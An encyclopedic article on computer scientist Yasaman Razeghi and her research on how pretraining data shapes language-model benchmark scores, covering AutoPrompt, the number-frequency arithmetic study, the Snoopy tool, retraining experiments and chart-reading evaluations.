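# Yasaman Razeghi: career and research on evaluating language models

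## Education, career and early research

Yasaman Razeghi is a computer scientist who studies how training text affects what language models can do. She wrote her doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), under Sameer Singh. In her best-known work, a 2022 paper, Razeghi, Singh, Robert Logan and Matt Gardner found that language models did arithmetic far more accurately with numbers that were common in their training text. The finding raised doubts about whether the models were reasoning at all. According to Murray, in *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check*, a UCI news article, Razeghi and Singh discussed the paper on a popular machine learning podcast, and Jeff Dean of Google and Gary Marcus of Robust.AI commented on it on Twitter.

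A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict missing or following words. After "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". Its pretraining data, the text it learns from before anyone adapts it to a particular task, can run to hundreds of gigabytes.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored by the share a model gets right. They can prepare a model for a benchmark by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of the task and so changing the numbers inside it. In few-shot prompting, they leave the model unchanged and put a few solved examples in the input before the question ("3 times 4 is 12, 5 times 6 is 30, 7 times 8 is"), and the model continues the pattern. Most of Razeghi's research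 examines how much these scores reflect general ability and how much they reflect what happened to be in the pretraining data.

### Education and posts

Razeghi did her undergraduate and master's studies at the University of Tehran. The speaker's biography for her November 2024 seminar talk at UC Irvine, *Evaluating Foundational Models Using Insights from Their Pretraining Data*, gives no years for either degree. She was at Irvine by the time of Shin, Razeghi and colleagues' *AutoPrompt* (2020), the earliest paper on her publication list. Her adviser, Sameer Singh, is a professor of computer science who works on the robustness and interpretability of models that handle text. He came to Irvine after a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, and postdoctoral work at the University of Washington (UC Irvine, *Sameer Singh*). Razeghi's interest in what test scores mean fitted the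 aims of UCI NLP, the university's natural language processing group, which include stress-testing models and "the benchmarks we judge them by".

Razeghi has two recorded posts in industry, neither with firm dates. Murray reported in advance that she would spend the summer of 2022 as an intern with Blueshift, a team at Google Research, but neither her home page nor the 2024 biography mentions the internship. An undated copy of her home page, *Yasaman Razeghi*, describes her as still a doctoral student and "currently a student researcher at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory. The newest papers on the page are from 2022 and her 2023 preprints are missing, so she probably held the DeepMind post in late 2022 or the first half of 2023, if she was keeping the page current.

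Her 2024 dissertation has the same title as the talk, *Evaluating Foundational Models Using Insights From Their Pretraining Data*. It covers the work on number frequency, a tool called Snoopy for exploring such frequencies, and a study of chart reading by models that take both images and text. She argues that benchmark scores need to be interpreted alongside the pretraining data.

What she has done since then is unclear, and no public source establishes her current role. Her entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, was current to November 2025 and gives no affiliation. UCI NLP's front page lists no current or former members. Her two conference papers from 2025, both with Singh, are weak evidence that she stayed at Irvine, because both had come out as preprints in 2024, while she was still a student.

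### Collaborators and smaller papers

Singh co-authored ten of the twelve conference papers that dblp lists for Razeghi. Logan, a fellow doctoral student at Irvine, worked with her on AutoPrompt, the 2022 study of number frequency, and Snoopy. Gardner, a principal researcher at Microsoft in 2022, worked on the last two. Taylor Shin, Razeghi and Logan were equal first authors of AutoPrompt. Yanai Elazar co-authored a short 2024 paper on finding the sources of models' mathematical reasoning in their pretraining data.

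Razeghi also worked with Rina Dechter in a different area of computer science. They wrote *Deep Bucket Elimination* (2021) with Kalev Kask, Pierre Baldi and others. It is named after a method of Dechter's that computes an exact total over all possible states of a probabilistic model by removing its variables one at a time, as *Bucket Renormalization for Approximate Inference* (2018) explains. Razeghi wrote a 2021 workshop paper on commonsense with Logan and Singh, and then worked with Henrique Santos, Mayank Kejriwal and others on *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022).

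Razeghi also co-wrote several later papers, listed in the ACL Anthology and with other people as first authors, on the input a model receives or the way it produces its output. *EchoPrompt* (2024), by Raja Sekhar Reddy Mekala, Razeghi and Singh, has models restate a question before answering it. When the model code-davinci-002 also wrote out its intermediate steps, restating the question brought average gains of 5% on numerical tasks and 13% on reading comprehension. *Selective Perception* (2024) uses a small model to cut long descriptions of a situation down to the parts a larger model needs in order to act. In the computer game NetHack, this shortened the input by 87% and raised the success rate. *Nudging* (2025) has a small instruction-following model supply words where a large, unadapted model is uncertain how to continue.

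*TurtleBench* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can write code to draw a geometric pattern from an image or a description. GPT-4V, one of the leading models when the test came out, solved 19% of the simplest tasks. Razeghi, Singh, Catarina Belém and Preethi Seshadri also studied whether models show gender bias on text without gender-related language, in a paper at the 2024 ICLR conference.

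### AutoPrompt

By 2020 the usual way to get good results from a pretrained model was to fine-tune it, which made it hard to tell where an ability came from. A fine-tuned model that sorts film reviews correctly may have learned this from the fine-tuning examples, or it may have had the ability already. Some researchers tried to find out with probing classifiers, small programs that learn to predict an answer from the numbers inside the model. But a probing classifier is itself trained, so its success doesn't prove that the model already had the ability.

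Shin and colleagues used fill-in-the-blank sentences instead. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two models with 110 million and 355 million parameters (numbers set during training), which are trained to fill in hidden words. If BERT completes "Obama was born in" with the right place, it has produced the fact without any further training. A wrong answer is weaker evidence, because the model might have answered correctly if the prompt had been worded differently. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, had raised accuracy on a test of facts from 31.1% to 39.6% by finding better wordings automatically and combining the answers. Any one prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model has learned, and a better prompt gives a tighter bound. Jiang and colleagues found their wordings by mining text and paraphrasing, which kept them close to ordinary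 English. AutoPrompt searches without that restriction for whatever string of words works best.

The method starts from a template that puts the input first, such as a sentence from a film review, then a few slots for "trigger" words, then a blank for the model to fill. The trigger words are the same for every input in a task. For RoBERTa, the search for trigger words produced a prompt that turned the review "a real joy." into "a real joy. atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", followed by the blank.

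To choose the trigger words, the program needs examples with known labels. It begins with placeholders in all the slots and improves them one at a time:

1. It runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the gradient of the log-probability of the correct label with respect to the vector that represents the current trigger word. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to that vector would raise the probability fastest.
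2. It takes the dot product of this gradient with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. The result estimates how much each word would help if it took the slot: score(w) = w · ∇ log p(correct label | prompt).
3. It keeps the top-scoring words, between 10 and 100 of them, and runs the model with each one in place, because the score is only a linear approximation.
4. It keeps the word that does best on a separate batch of examples and goes on to the next round. At the end it returns the prompt that scored highest on held-out data during the whole search.

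The gradient makes this practical because scoring the entire vocabulary takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the model, whereas trying every word in turn would take a separate run for each. Even so, the search over settings for the sentiment task took two days on eight graphics processors. The model's parameters never change. The search strategy came from earlier work by Eric Wallace, another of the paper's authors, who had used it in 2019 with Singh, Gardner and others to find word sequences that cause language models to make errors.

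The model fills the blank with a word, but the task calls for a label such as "positive", so AutoPrompt gives each label a set of answer words and adds up their probabilities to get the label's probability. It finds these sets in two steps. First, it trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the vector that the model computes at the blank. Then it applies the classifier to the model's output vector for each word in the vocabulary and picks the highest-scoring words for each label. The model gives a word a high probability when the word's output vector is closely aligned with the vector at the blank, so words that score highly for "positive" should be words that the model tends to produce after positive text. RoBERTa's sets were mostly intuitive, with "marvelous" and the fragment "philanthrop" for positive and "worse" and "incompetence" for negative. Using three answer words per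 label instead of one added about 5 points of accuracy for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, while the number of trigger words made little difference.

The sentiment test was SST-2, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews. For comparison, Shin and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand before running the search. It consisted of the review followed by "this movie was" and a blank, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as the answer words.

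| Accuracy on SST-2 (%) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | 63.2 | 85.2 |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Probing classifier | 83.4 | 88.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5 | 96.7 |

With the hand-written prompt, BERT classifies sentiment only somewhat better than chance. A nearly nonsensical prompt raises its score by 19 points without changing the model, though fine-tuning still does better. The paper also compared AutoPrompt with fine-tuning on only 10, 100 or 1,000 training examples, but a bug affected this comparison in the conference version. In the corrected results, fine-tuning also does better on sentiment at these sizes, while AutoPrompt can do better at judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it.

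For factual knowledge, Shin and colleagues used LAMA, a benchmark of facts in 41 relations such as place of birth or native language. They gathered up to 1,000 other facts for each relation to guide the search. They did not need to choose answer words, because each answer is the name of a place, language or person. BERT's first guess was correct 31.1% of the time with LAMA's hand-written prompts, 34.1% with the best single prompts of Jiang and colleagues, and 43.3% with AutoPrompt. The gain was small for relations that plain English expresses well, such as "was born in", and larger for those that are awkward to put into words. For the position that an athlete plays, AutoPrompt chose the triggers "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", which are ungrammatical but clearly related to sport.

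Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested. This conclusion rests on the search adding little information, since it contributes only five or seven words per relation. They also barred proper nouns, and any word that was an answer in the training facts, from serving as triggers, so that the prompt could not contain the answer. They acknowledge that when a few answers dominate the training examples, the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely. A prompt that steered BERT towards "French" for every native-language question would get many of them right even if BERT contained no information about the people concerned. The overall scores do not separate this effect from real recall, so some of the 12-point gain over the hand-written prompts may come from it.

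Failures are even harder to interpret. On two other benchmarks, one for paraphrase and one for entailment, neither hand-written nor automatic prompts did much better than chance, but Shin and colleagues did not conclude that BERT lacked those abilities. They were equally cautious about RoBERTa, the larger model, which scored 40.0% on factual questions that suited both models, compared with BERT's 45.2%.

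Another experiment in the paper is close to the subject of Razeghi's later work. It tested whether models could extract a fact from a sentence, such as an actor's birthplace from a line of biography. BERT with AutoPrompt got 90.7% right, against 58.0% for a system trained specifically for the task. Shin and colleagues then falsified the sentences, for example changing the actor Ryo Kase's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, and searched for new prompts on the altered data. A system that takes its answer from the sentence should do as well as before, and the specially trained one did, at 58.8%. BERT fell to 56.4% and RoBERTa fell from 60.3% to 29.0%, which showed that much of their earlier accuracy came from background knowledge learned in pretraining.

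## The 2022 study of number frequency and arithmetic

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J-6B, a public language model with 6 billion parameters, multiplied more accurately when the numbers were more common in its training text. Its accuracy was over 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with the less common 23. A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on "23 times 18" as on "24 times 18", because the same procedure solves both.

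Earlier researchers had looked for longer matches between test questions and training text. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could add two-digit numbers with 76.9% accuracy without any solved examples. Its developers argued that memorisation was unlikely to explain this, because phrases of the form "23 plus 18" were rare in its pretraining data. Razeghi and colleagues used a simpler measure, the frequency of the numbers themselves in training text.

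### Method

The team needed models whose pretraining data was public, which ruled out GPT-3. They used three from the research group EleutherAI: GPT-J-6B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, whose names end with their number of parameters in billions. All three were trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI compiled for training large language models, according to its *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022). *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 gibibytes of mostly English text from 22 sources, including web pages, patents and video subtitles. One source is a set of mathematics problems, which EleutherAI included to improve the models' mathematical ability, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023).

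The team counted every integer of up to six digits in the Pile. They also counted how often numbers and units of time occurred together, meaning within a window of five words. They then wrote questions for 11 datasets of three kinds:

- Two datasets tested plain arithmetic, with questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" or "What is 23 plus 18?" Each had 5,000 problems, made by combining 100 first numbers below 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50.
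- Two used the same numbers but replaced "times" or "plus" with the symbol "#", so that the model had to work out the operation from the solved examples.
- Seven asked for conversions between units of time, such as hours to minutes or decades to years. Most had 100 problems.

The team gave each model 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples before a question. Because the choice of examples can affect the score, the team averaged the results over five random selections.

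For the problem 23 × 18 = 414, they used three different counts from the Pile:

1. ω{23} is the number of times 23 appears at all.
2. ω{23, 18} is the number of times 23 and 18 appear within the five-word window.
3. ω{23, 414} is the number of times 23 appears that close to the correct answer, 414.

For each kind of count, the performance gap is the difference in average accuracy between the most and least frequent tenths:

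Δ = Acc(most frequent 10%) − Acc(least frequent 10%)

To calculate the gap by first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over all the problems that begin with the same number, such as 23 × 1 to 23 × 50, and ranked the 100 first numbers by frequency. The gap is the average accuracy for the ten most common numbers minus the average for the ten least common. With either of the other counts, each problem has its own frequency, so they compared the top 500 problems with the bottom 500.

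A gap of 0 means that the model did equally well at the two extremes. The measure excludes the 80% in between, but the team also plotted accuracy across the whole range. Even the least common of these numbers appear millions of times in the Pile.

### Results

Given two solved examples, GPT-J-6B got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher when the first number was among the ten most common than when it was among the ten least common. It must therefore have got at least 77.6% of the first group right and at most 22.4% of the second, so the overall score doesn't represent either group well. The gap was 79.3 points when the team ranked problems by how often the two numbers appeared together, and 89.9 points when they ranked them by how often the first number appeared near the answer.

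The table gives GPT-J-6B's accuracy and performance gap with two and eight examples. For the first four tasks, the gap is based on how often the first number appears. For the time conversions, it is based on how often the number and the starting unit appear together, as in "24 hours".

| Task | Accuracy, 2 shots (%) | Gap (points) | Accuracy, 8 shots (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 42.9 | 74.6 |
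| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 89.6 | 16.3 |
| Multiplication, hidden operation | 3.1 | 14.1 | 9.4 | 31.3 |
| Addition, hidden operation | 7.8 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Minutes to seconds | 25.5 | 62.5 | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Hours to minutes | 19.4 | 58.0 | 36.3 | 74.6 |
| Days to hours | 12.1 | 28.9 | 31.0 | 59.1 |
| Weeks to days | 13.1 | 43.5 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| Months to weeks | 30.1 | 8.5 | 80.9 | 33.8 |
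| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 45.4 | 55.0 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 99.6 | 0.0 |

Without any examples, the model scored 5.4% on multiplication and 1.6% on addition. Two examples raised addition to 88.2%, so the model already had most of the ability, but the question alone did not elicit it. AutoPrompt had found much the same with factual questions.

Hiding the operation made the tasks much harder. Even with 16 examples, GPT-J-6B got only 11.0% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 39.6 points, and 26.2% of the additions, with a gap of 38.5 points. Razeghi and colleagues suspected that the model was matching patterns from its pretraining data instead of inferring the operation.

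With two examples, the model did worse on six of the seven time conversions than on general multiplication. The researchers had expected the conversions to be easier because the second number is always the same (60 for hours to minutes, for instance). More examples usually raised both accuracy and the gap between common and rare numbers, so most of the improvement was on common numbers. The gaps for conversions are less reliable than those for arithmetic because each tenth contains only about ten problems. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 points with eight examples to 22.1 with 16, while accuracy hardly changed.

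Overall accuracy also limits how large the gap can be. In the conversion from decades to years, accuracy reached 99.6% with eight examples and the gap was zero. Even if every error had fallen in the least common tenth, the gap could have been no larger than about 4 points. The result with four examples is more informative, because accuracy was 96.7%, which would have allowed a gap of up to 33 points, but the measured gap was only 2.9. Frequency seems to have mattered little for this task once the model had a few examples. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the model could generalise because the task only requires adding a zero to the number, though they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing.

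The gap for addition is also hard to compare with the gap for multiplication because accuracy on addition is high. If accuracy on addition rose in a straight line from the rarest number to the most common, reaching 100% for the most common, an average of 88.2% would mean a gap of about 21 points. The measured gap of 16.8 points is not far below that, so it is weak evidence that addition depends less on frequency than multiplication does.

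The two smaller models were less accurate at arithmetic, and the problems they solved mostly involved common numbers. Their gaps in accuracy between common and rare numbers were smaller than GPT-J-6B's, but this doesn't mean that they depended less on frequency, because a model that gets almost everything wrong can't have a large gap.

In December 2022 the team published a revised version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*. Both numbers in each arithmetic problem now ranged from 0 to 99, which doubled the number of problems to 10,000 and made many of them harder. Accuracy fell to 25.5% on two-shot multiplication, with a gap of 69.2 points, and to 80.6% on two-shot addition, with a gap of 29.2. The team had also changed how they split the Pile into words before counting. The overall pattern is the same in both versions, as are the accuracies for the time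 conversions, but some of the gaps by number and unit differ by about 10 points, which gives an idea of how sensitive the measure is to the method of counting.

### Are common numbers easier to multiply?

Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, and they acknowledge possible confounders, other factors that vary with frequency. An obvious one is difficulty, because if common numbers are also smaller or rounder, a model might do better with them simply because the arithmetic is easier.

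Common numbers tend to be smaller and rounder. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, found both tendencies in 1.7 million uses of numbers in the British National Corpus, a collection of texts and recorded speech. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, studied the numbers from 1 to 99 in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n², which would make 10 about 25 times as common as 50 if only size mattered. In English, size alone accounted for 82% of the variation in log frequency. Multiples of 10 and 5 were more common than their size would predict, as were multiples of 2 and 3 to a lesser degree. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar skew towards round numbers and small integers in pretraining text.

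If the Pile follows this pattern, the ten most common first numbers are mostly single digits, and the ten least common are mostly large numbers such as 83 or 87. Multiplying by 1 only requires copying the other number. Multiplying by any other single digit takes one row of long multiplication, while multiplying by 87 takes two rows and a sum. Multiples of 10 are also easier, since their products always end in zero.

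Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested several small language models on 16,991 multiplications and found that accuracy generally fell as the amount of carrying increased. For example, 40 × 22 involves no carries, while 99 × 55 involves three. But 40 is probably also a more common number than 99, and Bolton and colleagues did not control for frequency. Their result could therefore partly reflect frequency, just as the 2022 result could partly reflect carrying.

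Neither version of the 2022 study controls for the size or roundness of the numbers. The published version does test another explanation, that the model had memorised whole problems. The team removed the combinations of two numbers and an answer on which GPT-J-6B averaged more than 85% accuracy, treating these as most likely memorised. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on frequency. Memorisation of whole problems is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the remaining problems still vary in difficulty.

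The comparison between 23 and 24 is better evidence that size isn't the full explanation, because the two numbers are almost equal and the model did worse with the smaller one. In the published version's illustrated example, the model correctly answered 432 for 24 × 18 but incorrectly answered 462 for 23 × 18. One pair of numbers can't settle the matter, though, and the last digit is easier to guess for multiples of 24, because they can end in only five different digits while multiples of 23 can end in any of the ten.

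Later work has only partly filled the gap. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, repeated the multiplication test at several model sizes and stages of training. The difference in accuracy between common and rare numbers grew during training. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did badly throughout, even with 16 examples. Comparing such similar models rules out differences in architecture and training data as explanations. But the questions covered the same range of numbers as the original preprint, so the common numbers were probably still easier to multiply. The growing difference could therefore reflect either frequency or difficulty, since a model might learn easy products first.

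*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a test of mathematical word problems, includes number size as a statistical control, partly because larger numbers are probably rarer in training data. The control therefore cannot separate the effect of a number's size from the effect of its frequency.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) comes closest to separating the effect of a number's frequency from that of its size. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to count the letters or words in lists of up to 100 items. The study compared their accuracy when the correct count was a number at least twice as common as its near neighbours with their accuracy when it was one or two away from such a number. The average size was the same in both groups, but the models were much more accurate when the answer was a common number.

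Roundness is less of a problem in this test, because counting 50 letters is no easier than counting 49. But the common number here is the answer, whereas the multiplication study mainly measured the frequency of a number in the question. A model that outputs common numbers when its uncertainty is high will be right more often when the correct answer is common, even if it counts no better. The result makes it more plausible that frequency itself affects accuracy in multiplication, but does not show how large that effect is.

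The 2022 results show that GPT-J-6B had no multiplication procedure that worked reliably across two-digit numbers. They don't determine how much of the 77.6-point gap came from frequency itself. Researchers could measure this by comparing numbers matched for size, last digit and amount of carrying, or by changing the frequencies in the training text and retraining the model.

The published version also considers the possibility that the model can multiply but fails to recognise rare numbers properly. Razeghi and colleagues argue that recognising numbers is part of numerical reasoning, and that numbers the model has seen millions of times are unlikely to be unfamiliar to it. They note that they tested only simple numerical tasks and simple counts, and that more complex patterns in the pretraining data might reveal a stronger effect.

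### Snoopy

Counting terms in a collection as large as the Pile takes a lot of computation, as does running a large model on thousands of questions. *Snoopy* (Razeghi, Mekala and colleagues, 2022) presents an online tool that provides both sets of results, so other researchers can explore the relationship without repeating this work. It covers the number tasks and more than 20 benchmarks in total, including tests of commonsense, language understanding and question answering.

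A user chooses one or more datasets, a model and a number of solved examples (two, four or eight). All three EleutherAI models are available for the number tasks, but only GPT-J-6B is available for the others. The user can also enter words or numbers to highlight, or upload a file that lists them.

Snoopy uses counts of single terms in the Pile and of pairs of terms that occur within five words of each other. For the number tasks, the terms are the numbers in each question. For the other benchmarks, they are normally all the words except very common ones such as "the", but users can choose a different set. The counts leave out terms that appear fewer than 100 times.

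The tool's main display is a graph with one point for each term. The horizontal axis shows the term's frequency in the Pile, and the vertical axis shows the model's average accuracy on questions that contain it. To show the overall trend, the tool divides the questions into ten groups by frequency and joins the groups' average accuracies with a line. Users can also combine several datasets or read individual questions, with frequent words in red and rare ones in blue.

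In a worked example, Razeghi and colleagues compared questions containing "he" with questions containing "she" on three benchmarks. GPT-J-6B classified the sentiment of film reviews more accurately when they contained "he", but the other two benchmarks showed no such advantage. Like the study it grew out of, Snoopy shows correlations and does not adjust for the difficulty of the questions. Users could compare numbers of similar size by highlighting them on the graph, as the team did with 11, 12, 23 and 24.

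## Later experiments on mathematical training data and charts

### Retraining on selected data

The 2022 study of number frequency compared questions that could differ in difficulty as well as frequency. Razeghi's next study of mathematical ability, *Backtracking Mathematical Reasoning of Language Models to the Pretraining Data* (2023), kept the questions the same and changed the training. Razeghi, Hamish Ivison of the University of Washington, and colleagues trained a finished model further on selected parts of its pretraining data and measured how its scores changed. Razeghi and Ivison were equal first authors. The team presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023 and in the Tiny Papers track at ICLR in 2024.

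The model had already learned from all of this text, so training it again on one part is roughly like giving that part more weight in the original mixture. If this raises the model's score more than further training on a random sample does, the researchers infer that the chosen part contributes to the ability.

This method is closer to a causal test than counting words is, because the researchers choose what the model trains on, and the difficulty of the questions can't explain a change in score on those same questions. It is still an approximation, since a stricter test would be to train a new model from scratch without the chosen text, which would take much more computation. Text may also influence a model more when the model sees it last than it did the first time, and the method misses text that helps only in combination with other text.

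The team used the version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, the smallest that did reasonably well on their tests. Its pretraining data was the Pile, from which they chose:

- DM-Math, a set of mostly school-level mathematics questions with answers.
- Computer code from GitHub, with and without the programmers' comments. Jason Wei and others had found that models trained on code did better when they wrote out their reasoning.
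- Documents containing both numbers and explanatory words such as "thus".
- The 3,000 passages most similar to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with written solutions. Because the search was expensive, it covered only 5% of the Pile.

For comparison, they also trained the model on GSM8K itself, which came out after the Pile.

Three of the tests were plain arithmetic, with 200 random questions each. The fourth was ASDiv, a benchmark of 2,305 elementary word problems. For ASDiv the team used chain-of-thought prompting, in which the solved examples include the working as well as the answer. In one example, a car park has 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The solution gives the starting number, then 3 + 2 = 5, then the answer. The model imitates this format on the new question. Each step it writes becomes part of the input it uses to predict the next words, so it can break a problem into several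 easy predictions.

Every test used eight solved examples. The team removed test questions that also appeared in the training text, including 247 found in DM-Math.

| Further training | Two-digit addition (%) | Three-digit addition (%) | Two-digit multiplication (%) | Word problems, chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 13.9 |
| Random sample | 62.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
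| DM-Math | 89.0 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Code with comments | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Code without comments | 43.0 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| Numbers and explanatory words | 54.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 13.1 |
| Passages similar to GSM8K (50 steps) | 74.5 | 21.0 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| GSM8K (50 steps) | 81.0 | 24.0 | 9.5 | 28.0 |

Except where the table gives 50 steps, the further training lasted 2,000 steps.

Training on DM-Math greatly improved the model's addition, but afterward it could no longer solve any of the word problems. Razeghi and colleagues conclude that mathematical data alone is not enough for chain-of-thought reasoning, because a model also needs general language skills to connect the steps. But the score of zero is hard to interpret. The model could solve 13.9% of the problems before the extra training, so the training must have destroyed an ability it already had. The model may have stopped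 writing out its working after 2,000 steps of training on bare questions and answers. DM-Math could still have contributed to chain-of-thought reasoning as part of the original training mixture.

Training on code with comments raised the score on word problems to 15.8%, 3 points higher than after training on random text but only 1.9 points higher than before any further training. That is a small effect for a single model. The paper also reports that code reduces arithmetic performance, but this applies only to two-digit addition, where accuracy fell by about 20 points. Scores on three-digit addition and multiplication had no comparable drop, but they started too low to drop much.

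Training on GSM8K for only 50 steps doubled the score on word problems. Training on the passages most similar to GSM8K improved addition but left word problems almost unchanged. The team suggest that their search may have missed the most useful passages, either because their measure of similarity was too crude or because they searched so little of the Pile. They describe the study as preliminary and caution that larger models might behave differently.

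### Simple questions about charts

Razeghi then turned to multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *Plot Twist* (2024), she, Dasgupta and colleagues asked whether models that do well on difficult questions about charts can also read the charts' basic details. Three of her four co-authors were at Google DeepMind, where she was a part-time intern while working on the paper. The team ran the experiments in April 2024, so she was probably still at DeepMind that year.

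The usual test was ChartQA, a 2022 benchmark of questions about real bar, line and pie charts. People wrote some of the questions and a program generated the rest. Many questions require several steps, such as finding two values and comparing them. But the charts come from only a few websites and usually have their values printed on them, as ChartQA's successor *ChartQAPro* (2025) points out, so a model can often answer by reading text.

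The team wrote elementary questions about two sets of charts. They generated the first set themselves, which gave them control over every detail. It consisted of scatter plots of simple functions, bar charts with up to five bars, and pie charts with the values printed in the slices. The second set was 70 charts from ChartQA's test questions, chosen without regard to those questions. The team wrote 218 elementary questions about these charts, so they could compare a model's scores on the original and elementary questions about the same images.

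Suppose a bar chart has three bars, with values of −60, 45 and 130, and a vertical axis that runs from −100 to 150. The five elementary questions ask for:

1. the highest value (130)
2. the lowest value (−60)
3. the number of bars (3)
4. the top of the axis (150)
5. the bottom of the axis (−100)

A ChartQA-style question might ask for the difference between the highest and lowest bars, which is 190. A person who can answer it can normally answer the elementary questions too. But if the values are printed on the bars, a model can subtract the printed numbers without using the axis.

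The team scored the answers in three ways. The standard measure requires the right answer, so 125 for the highest bar would be wrong. A looser measure accepts answers that are close relative to the whole range, and 125 is off by 2% of the 250-unit axis. The third, collective accuracy, is the share of charts for which the model answers every question correctly.

The table gives the results for five models. The last three columns are for the charts that the team generated.

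| Model | ChartQA questions (%) | Elementary questions, same charts (%) | Pie (%) | Bar (%) | Scatter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 67.4 | 57.9 | 88.5 | 53.2 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4V | 64.0 | 58.0 | 87.2 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| PaLI-3 | 69.7 | 37.7 | 65.8 | 26.5 | 38.1 |
| CogVLM | 64.0 | 49.8 | 51.9 | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| ChartLlama | 30.3 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

All five models did worse on the elementary questions than on ChartQA's own questions about the same charts. PaLI-3, a Google model with 5 billion parameters, had the highest ChartQA score and the widest gap, at 32 points. The smaller gaps are less certain. The paper seems to calculate its margins of error as if a model's five answers to the same question were independent, which would make the margins too narrow. There were also only 70 charts, so GPT-4V's gap of 6 points could be due to chance.

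On the generated charts, Gemini answered 52.6% of the questions correctly by the standard measure and 73.7% by the looser one, so many of its errors were near misses. It answered every question correctly for only 25.9% of the charts. The models did best on pie charts, where the answers were printed in the image, and the two strongest did worst on scatter plots, where they had to use the axes. The paper reports its scores by chart type as using the looser measure, but they average to the standard score for four of the five models, so they are probably standard scores.

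The hardest questions also varied by model. On scatter plots, GPT-4V did best when asked for the lower end of the horizontal axis, while Gemini and PaLI-3 did worst on that question.

In another experiment, the team put the correct answer in a chart's title. Gemini's accuracy rose from 37.1% to 77.7% and GPT-4V's from 40.3% to 79.4%. When the title gave a wrong answer, accuracy fell to about 32% for both, even though the team had instructed them to answer only from the figure. Changing a chart's appearance without changing its data also affected PaLI-3. Its accuracy on scatter plots fell from 29.5% to 21.3% when the team added grid lines, which normally help people, and rose to 43.7% when they used a different plotting library.

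The results show that a good ChartQA score did not guarantee basic chart reading in these models. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that the elementary questions may have differed too much from what the models saw in training, but they could not test this because the leading models' training data was secret. They could not count how often particular charts or questions appeared in it, the way they had counted numbers in the Pile.

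### Chart reading since 2024

Models have improved greatly since then. The best now score about 90% on ChartQA, according to *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Wang, Xia and colleagues introduced CharXiv, a benchmark of figures from scientific papers. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, got 47.1% of CharXiv's reasoning questions right. By July 2026, the best overall score on CharXiv was 93%. On ChartMuseum, a 2025 benchmark designed to test visual reasoning, the best score rose from about 63% to 86% by July 2026. People get 93%, according to ChartMuseum's website.

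*Plot Twist* argued that high scores on complex questions can hide simple failures, so high scores alone do not answer its objection. There is some evidence that they still overstate how well models read charts. Four leading models scored 92% to 95% on CharXiv but about 83% on an extended version made by Mercor, a company that tests AI models. The new questions might be harder, or the models might have learned from material close to the original questions.

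For *Chartography*, Garre and colleagues at the data company Surge AI asked professionals to write 100 questions about charts from their own fields. In one, the model has to use a contour map to estimate the wind speed that a building must withstand. The best model in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 45.0%. On Surge AI's leaderboard, Gemini 4 Argon has since scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%. These scores probably understate how well models read professional charts in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one leading model had failed.

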